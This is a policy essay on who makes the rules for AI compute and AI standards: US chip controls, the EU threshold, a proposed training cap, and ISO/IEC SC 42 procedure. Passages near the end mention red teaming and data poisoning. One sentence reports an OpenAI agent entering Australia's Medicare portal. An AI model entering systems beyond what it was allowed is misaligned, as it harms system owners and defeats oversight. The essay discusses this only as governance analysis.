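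Pressure can also get a law passed more easily than it can get people to carry the law out carefully. An outsider can read a statute, but can't easily see whether a bank clerk checks a passport or an examiner ignores a bad loan. When a rule depends on such work, those who write it have a practical reason to make other governments want it to succeed. This may have only a limited effect, since in the shell-company experiment the countries with the most say over the rule were not the most careful about following it.

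It is still hard to judge whether Kaul was right to say "increasingly". The imposed rules all date from 1968 to 1990, and the pandemic annex, the newest of the six cases, is the one where unsatisfied states are holding up the whole agreement. Yet the FATF's lists didn't lose their force after she made her forecast in 2013. The United Arab Emirates, a rich and well-connected state, went on the grey list in 2022 and tightened its controls to get off it in 2024. Both finance bodies have also admitted more countries. The Basel Committee added the rest of the G20, including China, India and Brazil, in 2009, and Indonesia became a full member of the FATF in 2023. By then the rules had already spread, so the new members gained a say over revisions to a system they had long followed.

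## Are the rules on access to AI computing power fairly made?

Governments control access to AI compute by licensing chip exports and regulating models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Some researchers also want a treaty that would cap the compute used in training. Indonesia could defy WHO because vaccine makers needed its viruses, but few countries have anything that the owners of AI compute need as badly.

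### Who has the chips

For *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres. Only 132 of them, in 33 countries, had specialized AI chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training models. The other nine could do little more than run models trained elsewhere.

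Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins look at where data centres are and which countries' companies own them and supply their chips. A Microsoft data centre in Brazil full of Nvidia chips is on Brazilian territory, but its owner and chip supplier are American. In earlier work, the three researchers argued that a state with compute on its territory is better placed to impose rules on AI. This is probably true, but the United States can also impose rules on data centres in other countries through the American companies that own them or supply their chips.

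A newer count, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), measures AI data centres by their power capacity. The United States had 67% of the world total in 2024, and announced plans would bring its share to 73% by 2030, when the ten largest national markets would have 93%. China would have only about 5% in 2030, but that estimate is probably too low because the count relies on sites the researchers could identify and on published plans. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, put China's share of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters at 15% in May 2025, and the United States' share at about three-quarters.

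Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the US number, according to Cai and Guan (2026) in *The Differentiated Global South*. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) finds 64 of them in South Africa. Counting buildings understates the gap because AI data centres are much larger than others. They make up 4% of the sites in the newer count but would have 29% of the power capacity by 2030.

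### Chip exports: from three groups to a list of suspects

The most ambitious attempt to ration chips worldwide was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, days before it left office. It divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy advanced chips almost without limit.
- Most other countries had a national cap equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards it, approved data-centre companies could import more, and a government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double its cap.
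- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal.

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy a third of the time, as assumed earlier for cloud customers, 50,000 chips perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. A country in the middle group could therefore have trained one very large model by pooling its whole allowance, but it could not have built an industry to rival the American one. The group included Switzerland, Israel and 17 of the 27 EU members.

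Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

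The department formally withdrew it only in November 2026, when issuing the rule that now governs much of the trade. The department's export-control bureau describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The new rule adds two main restrictions.

One US licence requirement depends on where the chips are going. Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials think buyers there are especially likely to pass chips on to China. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month.

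The other restriction is the licence requirement for chips going to data centres that serve companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. It applies above a set amount of compute, equal to about 750 H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate above, 750 chips would take about 15 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, roughly the number used to train a leading model in 2023. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the embargoed countries. A start-up in Kinshasa therefore faces the same limit as a large laboratory in Beijing, even though the US government has little concern about such start-ups.

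WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the legal authority for all of this. The department had backed the remote-access bill that the House passed in January, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. The bill has not become law.

In January 2026, after an agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Singapore, which cooperates closely with Washington, had no comparable agreement to protect it in November.

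### Europe's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

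These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that never offers its model in the EU has no duties under these provisions, even if criminals elsewhere use the model against European hospitals.

Member governments and the European Parliament agreed in late 2023 to add the threshold to the Commission's 2021 proposal, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose models famous and France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for them. Foreign governments were not part of those negotiations. Foreign companies had a little more influence, because American developers took part in drafting the code of practice that explains how to comply.

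Unlike the chip controls, the threshold does not deny anyone the computing power to build a model, and it applies equally to French, American and Chinese developers. Developers in a small country would rarely reach it, since 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 4,000 chips for 90 days at the rate used above. A Kenyan company that adapts a published model for Swahili speakers would use far less. People in Nairobi who use a tested model benefit from Europe's tests without paying for them, but European officials chose which risks to test for.

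### What a cap on training would freeze

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement. MIRI is a US non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². A coalition led by the United States and China would track chips and check how their owners used them. The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence, but people could keep using today's safe applications.

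Suppose state A has a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and state B has none. Under the cap, A can keep using its model, while B can train one with at most 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth as much. Normally, better methods would narrow the gap. If training became three times as efficient every year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would match A's old model in a little under six years. The limits on research would prevent much of this improvement, so B's disadvantage would last as long as the agreement did.

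B might fall behind even faster without a cap. If A quadrupled its training compute every year, it would reach 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP after three years, and B would need 64 times as much compute to catch up as it needs today. Whether B loses from the cap therefore depends on whether it could realistically have built a leading model. France or India might give up a great deal, but Haiti would give up very little, and Haitians would be just as safe from superintelligence as Americans.

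A could compensate B by guaranteeing access to its existing models. B would have to trust that guarantee for years, and A might be tempted to withdraw it in an unrelated dispute. If A published the models' weights instead, nobody could take them back, but criminals could use them too. A could also retire its strongest models, which would treat the two states more equally but leave both without useful software. States that remember how slowly the nuclear powers have kept their promise to disarm would probably want more from an AI treaty from the start.

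The cap's low level also gives small states more power to undermine it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 40,000 chips for 90 days, so only a few countries could break a cap set there. A run of 10²⁴ takes about 400 chips, which almost any government could afford. Containment at this level is a weakest-link good, because most countries could undermine it on their own, so A would need B's cooperation, or enough control over chips to manage without it.

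### Applying the five questions

The three kinds of rule fare differently on the fairness test set out earlier. No government has adopted MIRI's draft, so its results reflect what the text proposes or would probably lead to.

| Question | US chip controls | EU threshold | MIRI's draft cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda? | US officials | EU institutions | MIRI, then the US and China |
| Who was present? | US departments, with public comments afterwards | Member states and the European Parliament | No government so far |
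| Who could change the text? | US companies and a few foreign governments | Member states and, on the code, companies | Mainly the US and China |
| Who could refuse? | Any buyer, but with few other suppliers | Any developer, by leaving the EU market | States with their own chips, under heavy pressure |
| Who gained? | The US, at a cost to the five added countries | The public, at a cost to large developers | Everyone if the danger is real, and otherwise states that already have strong models |

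The chip controls are the least fairly made. The November rule took effect on the 19th, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A government can submit objections like anyone else, but only after its companies have started complying.

Some governments have obtained better terms by other means. The United Arab Emirates, which had money to invest in American technology, won licence-free imports for named recipients. China obtained access to Nvidia's H200 chip, but could also refuse it because it has chipmakers of its own. About 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), because the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy domestic processors.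 Nvidia has since stopped the shipments without explaining why.

By contrast, Singapore and Malaysia signalled that they would cooperate. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister offered the next day to help US officials carry out checks in the country, and that Malaysia's trade minister said operators should comply. The department has said it may respond to tolerance of evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting. Both countries are worse off than before the rule, but cooperating harms them less than refusing would. This is what Gruber's theory predicts, and it counts against the idea that states won't cooperate on terms they had no part in setting. However, their compliance is only weeks old, and carrying out checks is harder than promising them.

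The end of the Diffusion Rule is weak evidence on the other side. The Commerce Department gave resentment abroad as one of its reasons for abandoning the rule. But a new administration had just taken office, Nvidia had lobbied hard, and the US government eventually replaced the rule with another unilateral one.

### Acting alone

The United States could put its November rule into effect within three days of releasing it, while WHO's members have spent years working on the pandemic annex. Speed matters if a rival can buy enough chips before a rule takes effect to make it pointless.

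Supporters also argue that the rule protects security. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, told Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*) that many Chinese laboratories had been renting advanced compute abroad. One example he gives is Moonshot, a Chinese company that, according to the White House, trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. This is good evidence that the earlier controls had a gap, but it is less clear that closing the gap makes anyone outside the United States safer. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praises the rule for protecting both national security and "America's lead in the AI race". These two aims can conflict. A Malaysian judging the rule's fairness might accept a burden that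 kept dangerous AI from criminals, but has no reason to accept one that protects an American commercial advantage.

A third argument for rules made by one state is that they don't rely on an agreement that a weak member could undermine. American law applies to chips even after they leave the country, so Washington doesn't need Malaysia's agreement, but it does need Malaysian customs officers to help enforce the controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an analysis of trade data consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Evasion on that scale doesn't prove that the controls failed, since China might have bought far more without them, but a chip supplier acting alone still depends on other states' enforcement.

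The rule may also make other countries more dependent on American companies. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects it to hurt telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Those that rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that foreign companies' services can be restricted or withdrawn when politics change. A government that responds by renting from Microsoft may have reliable computing for years, but it will have even less bargaining power when Washington writes the next rule.

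Sudden rule changes also do harm. Between January 2025 and November 2026, a Malaysian data-centre developer had to plan for a cap on its country's chips, then for no cap, then for a licence. Hendrichs says lenders wait if a developer can't tell them when its chips will arrive. Rules that one government can make in three days are also easy for it to reverse. Supporters praise this speed, but it looks like a disadvantage to anyone who has to invest under the rules.

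American control of the supply of AI chips looks secure for several years, which gives Washington little selfish reason to negotiate. Critics have long predicted that the controls would create rival suppliers, and they are partly right about China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips are taking over the market there. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Brazil and Malaysia could not buy many Huawei chips even if they wanted to.

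### Limits in exchange for access

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes an international bargain with three layers:

1. Binding rules would cover only extreme risks that cross borders: loss of control over the most advanced systems, and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm.
2. Voluntary cooperation would produce shared testing methods and common formats for reporting incidents.
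3. Each state would decide everything else for itself, including its rules on content and data.

The binding layer would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also had abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. This would restrict latecomers much less than MIRI's cap. If both conditions must hold, state B could copy state A's five-year-old model without coming under the rules, because the copy's abilities would not go beyond the state of the art. But a copy of a dangerous model is as dangerous as the original. A better test would be based on what a model can do, regardless of whether an earlier model could do it too.

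Stauffacher cites as a precedent the treatment of the largest banks after 2008, when regulators agreed on extra rules for banks whose failure could bring down others and left the rest to national supervisors. This supports his case for narrow rules, but not for negotiating them among all states at the UN. The bank rules were made by the Basel Committee and a similar body, the Financial Stability Board, and most countries belong to neither.

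He argues that most states won't accept binding limits unless they also get access to AI. He wants them to have several kinds of help: support in adapting existing models, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. He warns that many people in developing countries think the nuclear powers shared less peaceful technology than they promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

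These offers differ more as rewards for signing than he allows. Anyone can download Apertus, including people in countries that reject the agreement, so it gives no government a reason to sign. A regional computing centre, by contrast, can reserve its chips for countries that accept the limits and suspend any country that breaks them. Barrett would therefore put compute at the centre of the bargain, with open models as a useful extra. But many governments want to stop depending on access that others can suspend, and a fair agreement would need an independent body to decide when a suspension was justified.

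Civil society groups from developing countries have asked for access without offering a similar bargain. In a joint statement in July 2026, two networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for "a global facility for public compute" (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). A central hub would coordinate AI research centres in several places, which researchers from developing countries could use. The networks also want the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to apply to AI.

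The usefulness of such a facility would depend largely on its size. The world had AI compute equal to 17.1 million H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A facility with 10,000 of these chips would have about 0.06% of that. Shared equally among 100 countries, it would give each one 100 chips, enough to adapt an open model to a local language but far too few to train a leading one. Stauffacher thinks adaptation provides most of the benefit to development, and if he is right, a modest facility could be good value. It would still give governments little bargaining power.

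Cai and Guan, at Fudan University in Shanghai, go further and argue that including developing countries in AI governance depends more on "capability provision" than on representation. They have a point, because a delegation whose experts have never tested a large model can't easily tell whether 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ is the right threshold. But chips alone don't give a country a say over the rules, as Singapore discovered in November. If donors decide how many chips to supply and when to take them back, recipients may become more capable but have no more influence over the rules.

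The facility would also need US permission in some countries. If Brazil hosted a centre that no US company owned, the centre's suppliers would need a licence to provide advanced Nvidia chips. Kenya, whose power grid is relatively stable, is not among the five countries added in November. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting other US officials. The procedure does not require consulting Kenya's government.

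## Who writes the technical standards for AI, and who is absent?

Any country with full membership of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, can join the main international committee on AI standards. By contrast, no foreign government had a formal role when American officials wrote the chip controls. ISO is a network of national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is a similar network for electrical technology. They created the joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. Although it is easy to join, people from a small number of mostly rich countries hold most of the posts that shape its texts.

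### The path of one proposal

On 20 April 2026 Singapore announced that it had proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is the first international standard of its kind. It covers benchmarking, which scores a system against fixed criteria, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers.

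By then the project was well under way. The vote on whether to start it had closed by 10 June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. Work began on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, an entry in the project list of DIN, Germany's standards body. A government that first heard of the project through Singapore's announcement heard ten months after the vote on its scope had closed.

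Countries can join SC 42 as participating or observing members. Participating members vote on the committee's work and can appoint experts to the working groups that write its texts. Observing members receive drafts and can comment on them, but can't appoint experts. The procedure comes from ISO/IEC (2026), the latest edition of a rulebook called the Directives. A project like Singapore's goes through these steps:

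1. Proposal: a member submits a scope and at least an outline of the text. The committee accepts the project if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and at least five of them offer experts.
2. Drafting: a working group of experts writes the text until its members reach a consensus. SC 42 shares the group responsible for Singapore's project with SC 7, a committee on software engineering.
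3. Comment: the whole committee has at least eight weeks to comment on the draft. This step is optional for a Technical Specification, the type of document Singapore proposed.
4. Ballot: participating members vote on the final draft over eight weeks.
5. Publication: ISO and IEC sell the finished text.

Committees use Technical Specifications for subjects that are still developing, and these can contain requirements, much as full International Standards do. In June 2026 ISO still listed Singapore's document as a newly registered project, but the last steps can be quick. The final ballot on a companion document, an overview of AI testing, ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and ISO published it that November (ISO, 2025).

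### How many countries can block a text?

To pass its final ballot, an International Standard needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, eight votes against are enough to block the standard, even though the two-thirds rule alone would allow ten.

Singapore's document is a Technical Specification, so it has to pass only the two-thirds test, and it would take eleven opponents to block it. ISO and IEC also have a faster type of document for urgent needs, the Publicly Available Specification, which requires a simple majority.

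| Type of document | What approval requires | Opponents needed to block it, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 8 |
| Technical Specification | Two-thirds in favour | 11 |
| Publicly Available Specification | More than half in favour | 15 |

National bodies outside the committee can also vote on an International Standard, and their votes count towards the one-quarter limit on negative votes. Suppose participating members vote 24 to six for a standard, and ten outside bodies split evenly. Although 80% of participating members approve it, the standard fails because 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5%, are negative. Countries that never joined the committee can therefore help block an International Standard, but not a Technical Specification.

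Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If eight of 30 members oppose an International Standard but two of them give no technical reason, only 28 votes count. Six opponents out of 28 is about 21%, so the standard passes. If a country has nobody who can write a technical objection, its vote against a standard may not count.

ISO has also changed who votes on standards from joint working groups. Votes from participating members of all the parent committees will now count, with one vote per country. If the change applies to Technical Specifications, countries that belong only to the software committee will also be able to vote on Singapore's text.

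### Why drafting matters more

Members can only accept or reject the text as drafted. Under the Directives, they cannot make a yes vote on an International Standard conditional on later changes, so a country that wants different wording needs to get it into the text before the ballot.

*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a proposal that Britain's standards body, BSI, published for comment, covers only systems that take text and return text. It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The document would describe what testers need to examine but would not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts.

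These limits make the project manageable, but they also restrict what the finished document can do for other countries. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was using websites, not just returning text. A company could follow every part of Singapore's specification and still not know whether its agents break into government systems. Any country that wanted agents included had to say so before the vote closed in June 2025.

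Suppose a Kenyan expert wants to require tests in every language in which a company sells its product. In the working group, she has to persuade perhaps a dozen colleagues, and one good example of a chatbot giving dangerous advice in Swahili may be enough. If Kenya waits for the ballot, it needs ten other countries to vote no with it. Even then, they would only block the document, which does nothing for Swahili speakers.

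A single expert can't block consensus. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection meets that description. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objection is "not akin to a right to veto". They can note it and proceed, and the objector can appeal.

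If SC 42 skips the comment stage for Singapore's document, countries without an expert in the working group may not get a formal say until the final ballot. By then, even a good technical change is unwelcome because it would require another vote. An objector would also have trouble finding allies. An earlier edition of the ISO/IEC Directives banned formal discussion of a document at meetings while a ballot on it was open, and barred members from circulating their positions through official channels.

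Votes still matter as a threat, because drafters who expect eleven countries to object have good reason to change the text before the ballot. But the threat works only if those countries can explain early what they want changed, which again takes people who understand the subject.

### Who takes part

SC 42 grew from 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020, according to ISO, to 49 and 26 by September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). More than a third of those 75 members were from developing countries, while the bloc of 134 developing countries that Oweke represented makes up about 70% of the UN's members. The committee's figure also includes observers, who can't appoint drafters.

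Enterprise Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts at the committee's April 2026 meeting. If the estimate was right, about half of the committee's members did not attend, although they could have discussed the testing standard there in person or online. Of the seven foreign countries the agency named as attending, only China counts itself as a developing country.

Readers can compare membership with more influential positions using lists of names from the parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024, 2026).

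| Group | Total | From low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Members of SC 42, September 2025 | 75 | More than a third, by the committee's own count of developing countries |
| Participating members at the parent committee's meeting, May 2026 | 25 | 5 (Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa) |
| Leaders of SC 42's working groups, November 2024 | 13 | 2 (China and South Africa) |
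| Documents with a named editor, October 2020 | 11 | 2 (China and India) |

The dates differ and the numbers are small, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, poorer countries appear to have a smaller share of the posts that control drafting than of the membership. Four of the eleven documents had British editors, and none had an editor from Africa or Latin America. Both leaders of the group that has Singapore's project were British in 2024. SC 42 has had an American chair since it began, and an American body runs its secretariat.

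Organizations that do not represent countries can take part but cannot vote. ISO lists 29 of them, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and UNESCO. Ten are European, among them the European Commission and the European Parliament. None of the 29 is a regional organization from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

SC 42 is not unusual. The *World Development Report 2025*, cited in CEN-CENELEC's *Closing the Digital Standards Gap*, found that low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented in international work on digital standards. These countries often adopt standards that others wrote, and may then depend on technology that suits them poorly.

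### Money, expertise and employers

ISO and IEC don't pay the experts who write standards. National bodies, employers or the experts themselves bear the cost. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, had 61 active projects in September 2025. If following each one properly took 100 hours a year, a country would need between three and four full-time specialists to follow them all. Microsoft could easily afford this, but a small country's standards office may have nobody to spare, since it also covers food, cement and electrical plugs.

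Companies provide many of the experts. Each country forms a national committee to settle its position, and INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin among the members of the American one. Company staff know which tests are practical and how systems fail, and writing a good standard requires that knowledge. But they also have a reason to prefer tests that their employers already run and do well on.

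An expert's nationality can also be misleading. When ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 proposed guidance on the quality of generative AI's output, the suggested project leader had an Indian email address at ABB, an engineering company based in Switzerland. The appointment would give India an experienced drafter, but not necessarily give the Indian government or Indian patients more influence.

Influence over technical standards depends on organization as well as money and market power. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about international product standards. European companies tended to do better, largely because their national standards bodies told them about new projects early and presented a single position. American standards-setting was more fragmented. This is encouraging for small countries, because good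 organization is cheaper than a large technology industry. Singapore's success in starting a project fits this explanation.

Much of the public debate has been about China, which has offered companies tax credits or subsidies for sending experts and submitting proposals. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, finds that China is now the most active participant in ISO and IEC. But China's rise mostly reflects the growth of its economy and innovation, whereas European countries have more influence than their innovation would predict. The paper finds no clear evidence so far that any country has captured the system.

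This is a useful answer to American fears, but innovation is a poor measure of who deserves a say. If seats were strictly in proportion to innovation, a country that used AI in its hospitals but built none would have almost no say. Under Kaul's principle, it would have a say because the standard affects its patients.

Staying away can be sensible, however. A good method for testing chatbots is close to a best-effort public good, so Kenya can use one that Singapore and its partners write. A country loses more by being absent when a standard involves choices on which countries differ, such as which languages to test or which kinds of answer count as harmful. A country with two experts to spare would do better to assign them to the few projects that involve such choices than to try to follow all 61.

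### How voluntary standards come to bind

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives international standards legal weight through its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Governments generally have to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a regulation has a legitimate aim, such as safety, and follows the international standard, trade judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

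Suppose Brazil required an independent laboratory to test AI medical scanners in Portuguese, while an international standard let manufacturers do their own testing in English. A country that exports scanners could argue that the standard was good enough and Brazil should have followed it. The agreement covers only products, so a chatbot sold as an online subscription would probably fall under the WTO's services agreement, which gives international standards less weight.

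These rules can also help weaker countries. The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters. Peru, which exported a different species, used an international food standard to challenge the EU's rule and won in 2002.

In 2000, WTO members agreed on six principles for making international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and the development dimension. Under the last, standards bodies should look for practical ways to help developing countries take part. The ISO/IEC Directives cite all six as principles that the two organizations' procedures should safeguard.

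In 2012, the WTO's appeal judges ruled in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels that a regional agreement's standard was not an international one, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. This is good evidence that an exclusive process can reduce a rule's authority, as the legitimacy reading of Kaul's claim suggests. But SC 42 would probably count as open even if most poor countries couldn't afford to send anyone and no African expert helped write its standards. Enforcement has also weakened, because the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

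The EU gives some voluntary standards legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write "harmonised standards" for particular laws. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but this is usually riskier and more expensive. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, writes the standards for the EU's AI Act.

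Only European countries' standards bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC, which can adopt SC 42's texts but don't have to. Kenya could therefore get a clause into an SC 42 standard and find it missing from the version that Kenyan exporters have to follow in Europe. American companies can take part more easily, because their European subsidiaries can join national committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, while about 9% came from civil society.

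Public procurement makes standards matter even where no law mentions them. A health ministry can require bidders to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organizations manage AI, which Singapore has adopted nationally. The WTO's procurement agreement, which binds only some WTO members, requires public buyers to base technical specifications on international standards where appropriate. A small supplier may then have to pay for an audit against requirements that its competitors helped to write.

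Courts may also consider standards when they judge a state's due diligence. If the United States required companies to follow Singapore's specification, it could cite that requirement after an accident abroad. This would be a reasonable defence if a chatbot had given harmful advice, but a poor one if an agent had broken into a hospital's computers.

### Do the remedies work?

The best evidence on travel funds comes from food standards. In 2003 two UN agencies set up a trust fund that paid for more than 2,000 people from developing countries to attend meetings of the Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body. Its successor, which began in 2016, mainly supports several years of work within each country, such as training officials and organizing national committees. The change suggests that the sponsors no longer thought attendance was enough.

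Travel is probably a smaller obstacle in SC 42, since about half of the roughly 250 people at its main meetings attend online. But a country still needs an expert with time to read the drafts. Paying part of a specialist's salary for three years would probably achieve more than paying for six flights.

Twinning pairs an inexperienced national body with an experienced one, for example to share a leadership post. ISO (2026) moved its twinning policy out of the Directives and into separate guidance from 5 October 2026. ISO says the rules still exist, but the change makes them less prominent. There is no good evidence that twinning has yet affected an AI standard. The new Directives also encourage secretariats to consider chairs from other countries. SC 42's choice of chair when its American chair's term ends in December 2027 may show whether this encouragement has any effect.

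Regional cooperation looks more promising because it reduces each country's work. If five neighbours divided SC 42's 61 projects, each would follow about twelve. At 100 hours a project, each country would need less than one full-time specialist. If the five also voted together, they would have five of the eleven votes needed to block a Technical Specification in a ballot of 30. Singapore already leads work on AI standards for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. It planned a training workshop for ASEAN members with the American standards body, alongside the April meeting.

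Moving AI standards to a body where every government has a seat would not necessarily give every government influence over them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has 194 member states. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were shaping ITU facial recognition standards by submitting drafts, and that developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as policy.

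Free access to standards would help the people who have to use them. The 2025 overview of AI testing costs 159 Swiss francs, and 40 texts at that price would cost 6,360. In 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make its standard on AI terminology free. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest required access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. ISO and IEC, which depend partly on sales revenue, later sued the Commission over access to standards based on their texts. But making every published standard free would do little for drafting, because committee members already receive the drafts.

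ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) describes four joint commitments that ISO, IEC and ITU made at a standards summit in Seoul in December 2025. More than 300 people from 65 countries were due to attend. The three organizations promised to take more account of social effects, deepen their understanding of human rights, build a more inclusive community and work with companies on training. The commitments contain no figures or deadlines, so it is hard to show that the organizations have broken them. CEN and CENELEC list five programmes that support wider participation, but they report no results.

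The clearest result so far is the growth of SC 42 itself, whose number of national bodies rose by about 60% in less than five years. This growth doesn't show whether the new members changed any text. The committee could find out with little extra work, because it already has to respond to every comment on a committee draft. It could publish how many comments came from each country and how many it accepted. The United States Studies Centre recommends that standards bodies publish more about votes, proposals and contributions.

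### Would wider participation slow the work?

AI companies release new models every few months, while a standard can take years. Under the new Directives, ISO and IEC will cancel projects that don't reach approval within 36 months, although International Standards can have up to one more year. If the limit runs from the start of Singapore's project, the drafters have until September 2028. By then, many people will be using agents that the specification wasn't meant to cover. Each additional country could bring more comments and make agreement harder.

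This is a serious concern, but the delay need not be long. A comment stage would add eight weeks for replies and up to four for compiling them, or at most twelve weeks out of a 36-month limit (about 8%). If 40 countries each sent ten comments and the working group spent five minutes on each comment, it would need about 33 hours of meetings. Difficult comments would take longer, but some would identify problems that users would otherwise discover after publication.

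Europe's experience also suggests that broad participation isn't the main cause of delay. The Commission wanted the AI Act's harmonised standards by April 2025, and JTC 21 missed the deadline even though only European countries had votes. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups finish some late drafts and to allow publication without a separate final vote. When a project runs late, consultation is an obvious thing to cut, so countries that want influence need to take part from the start.

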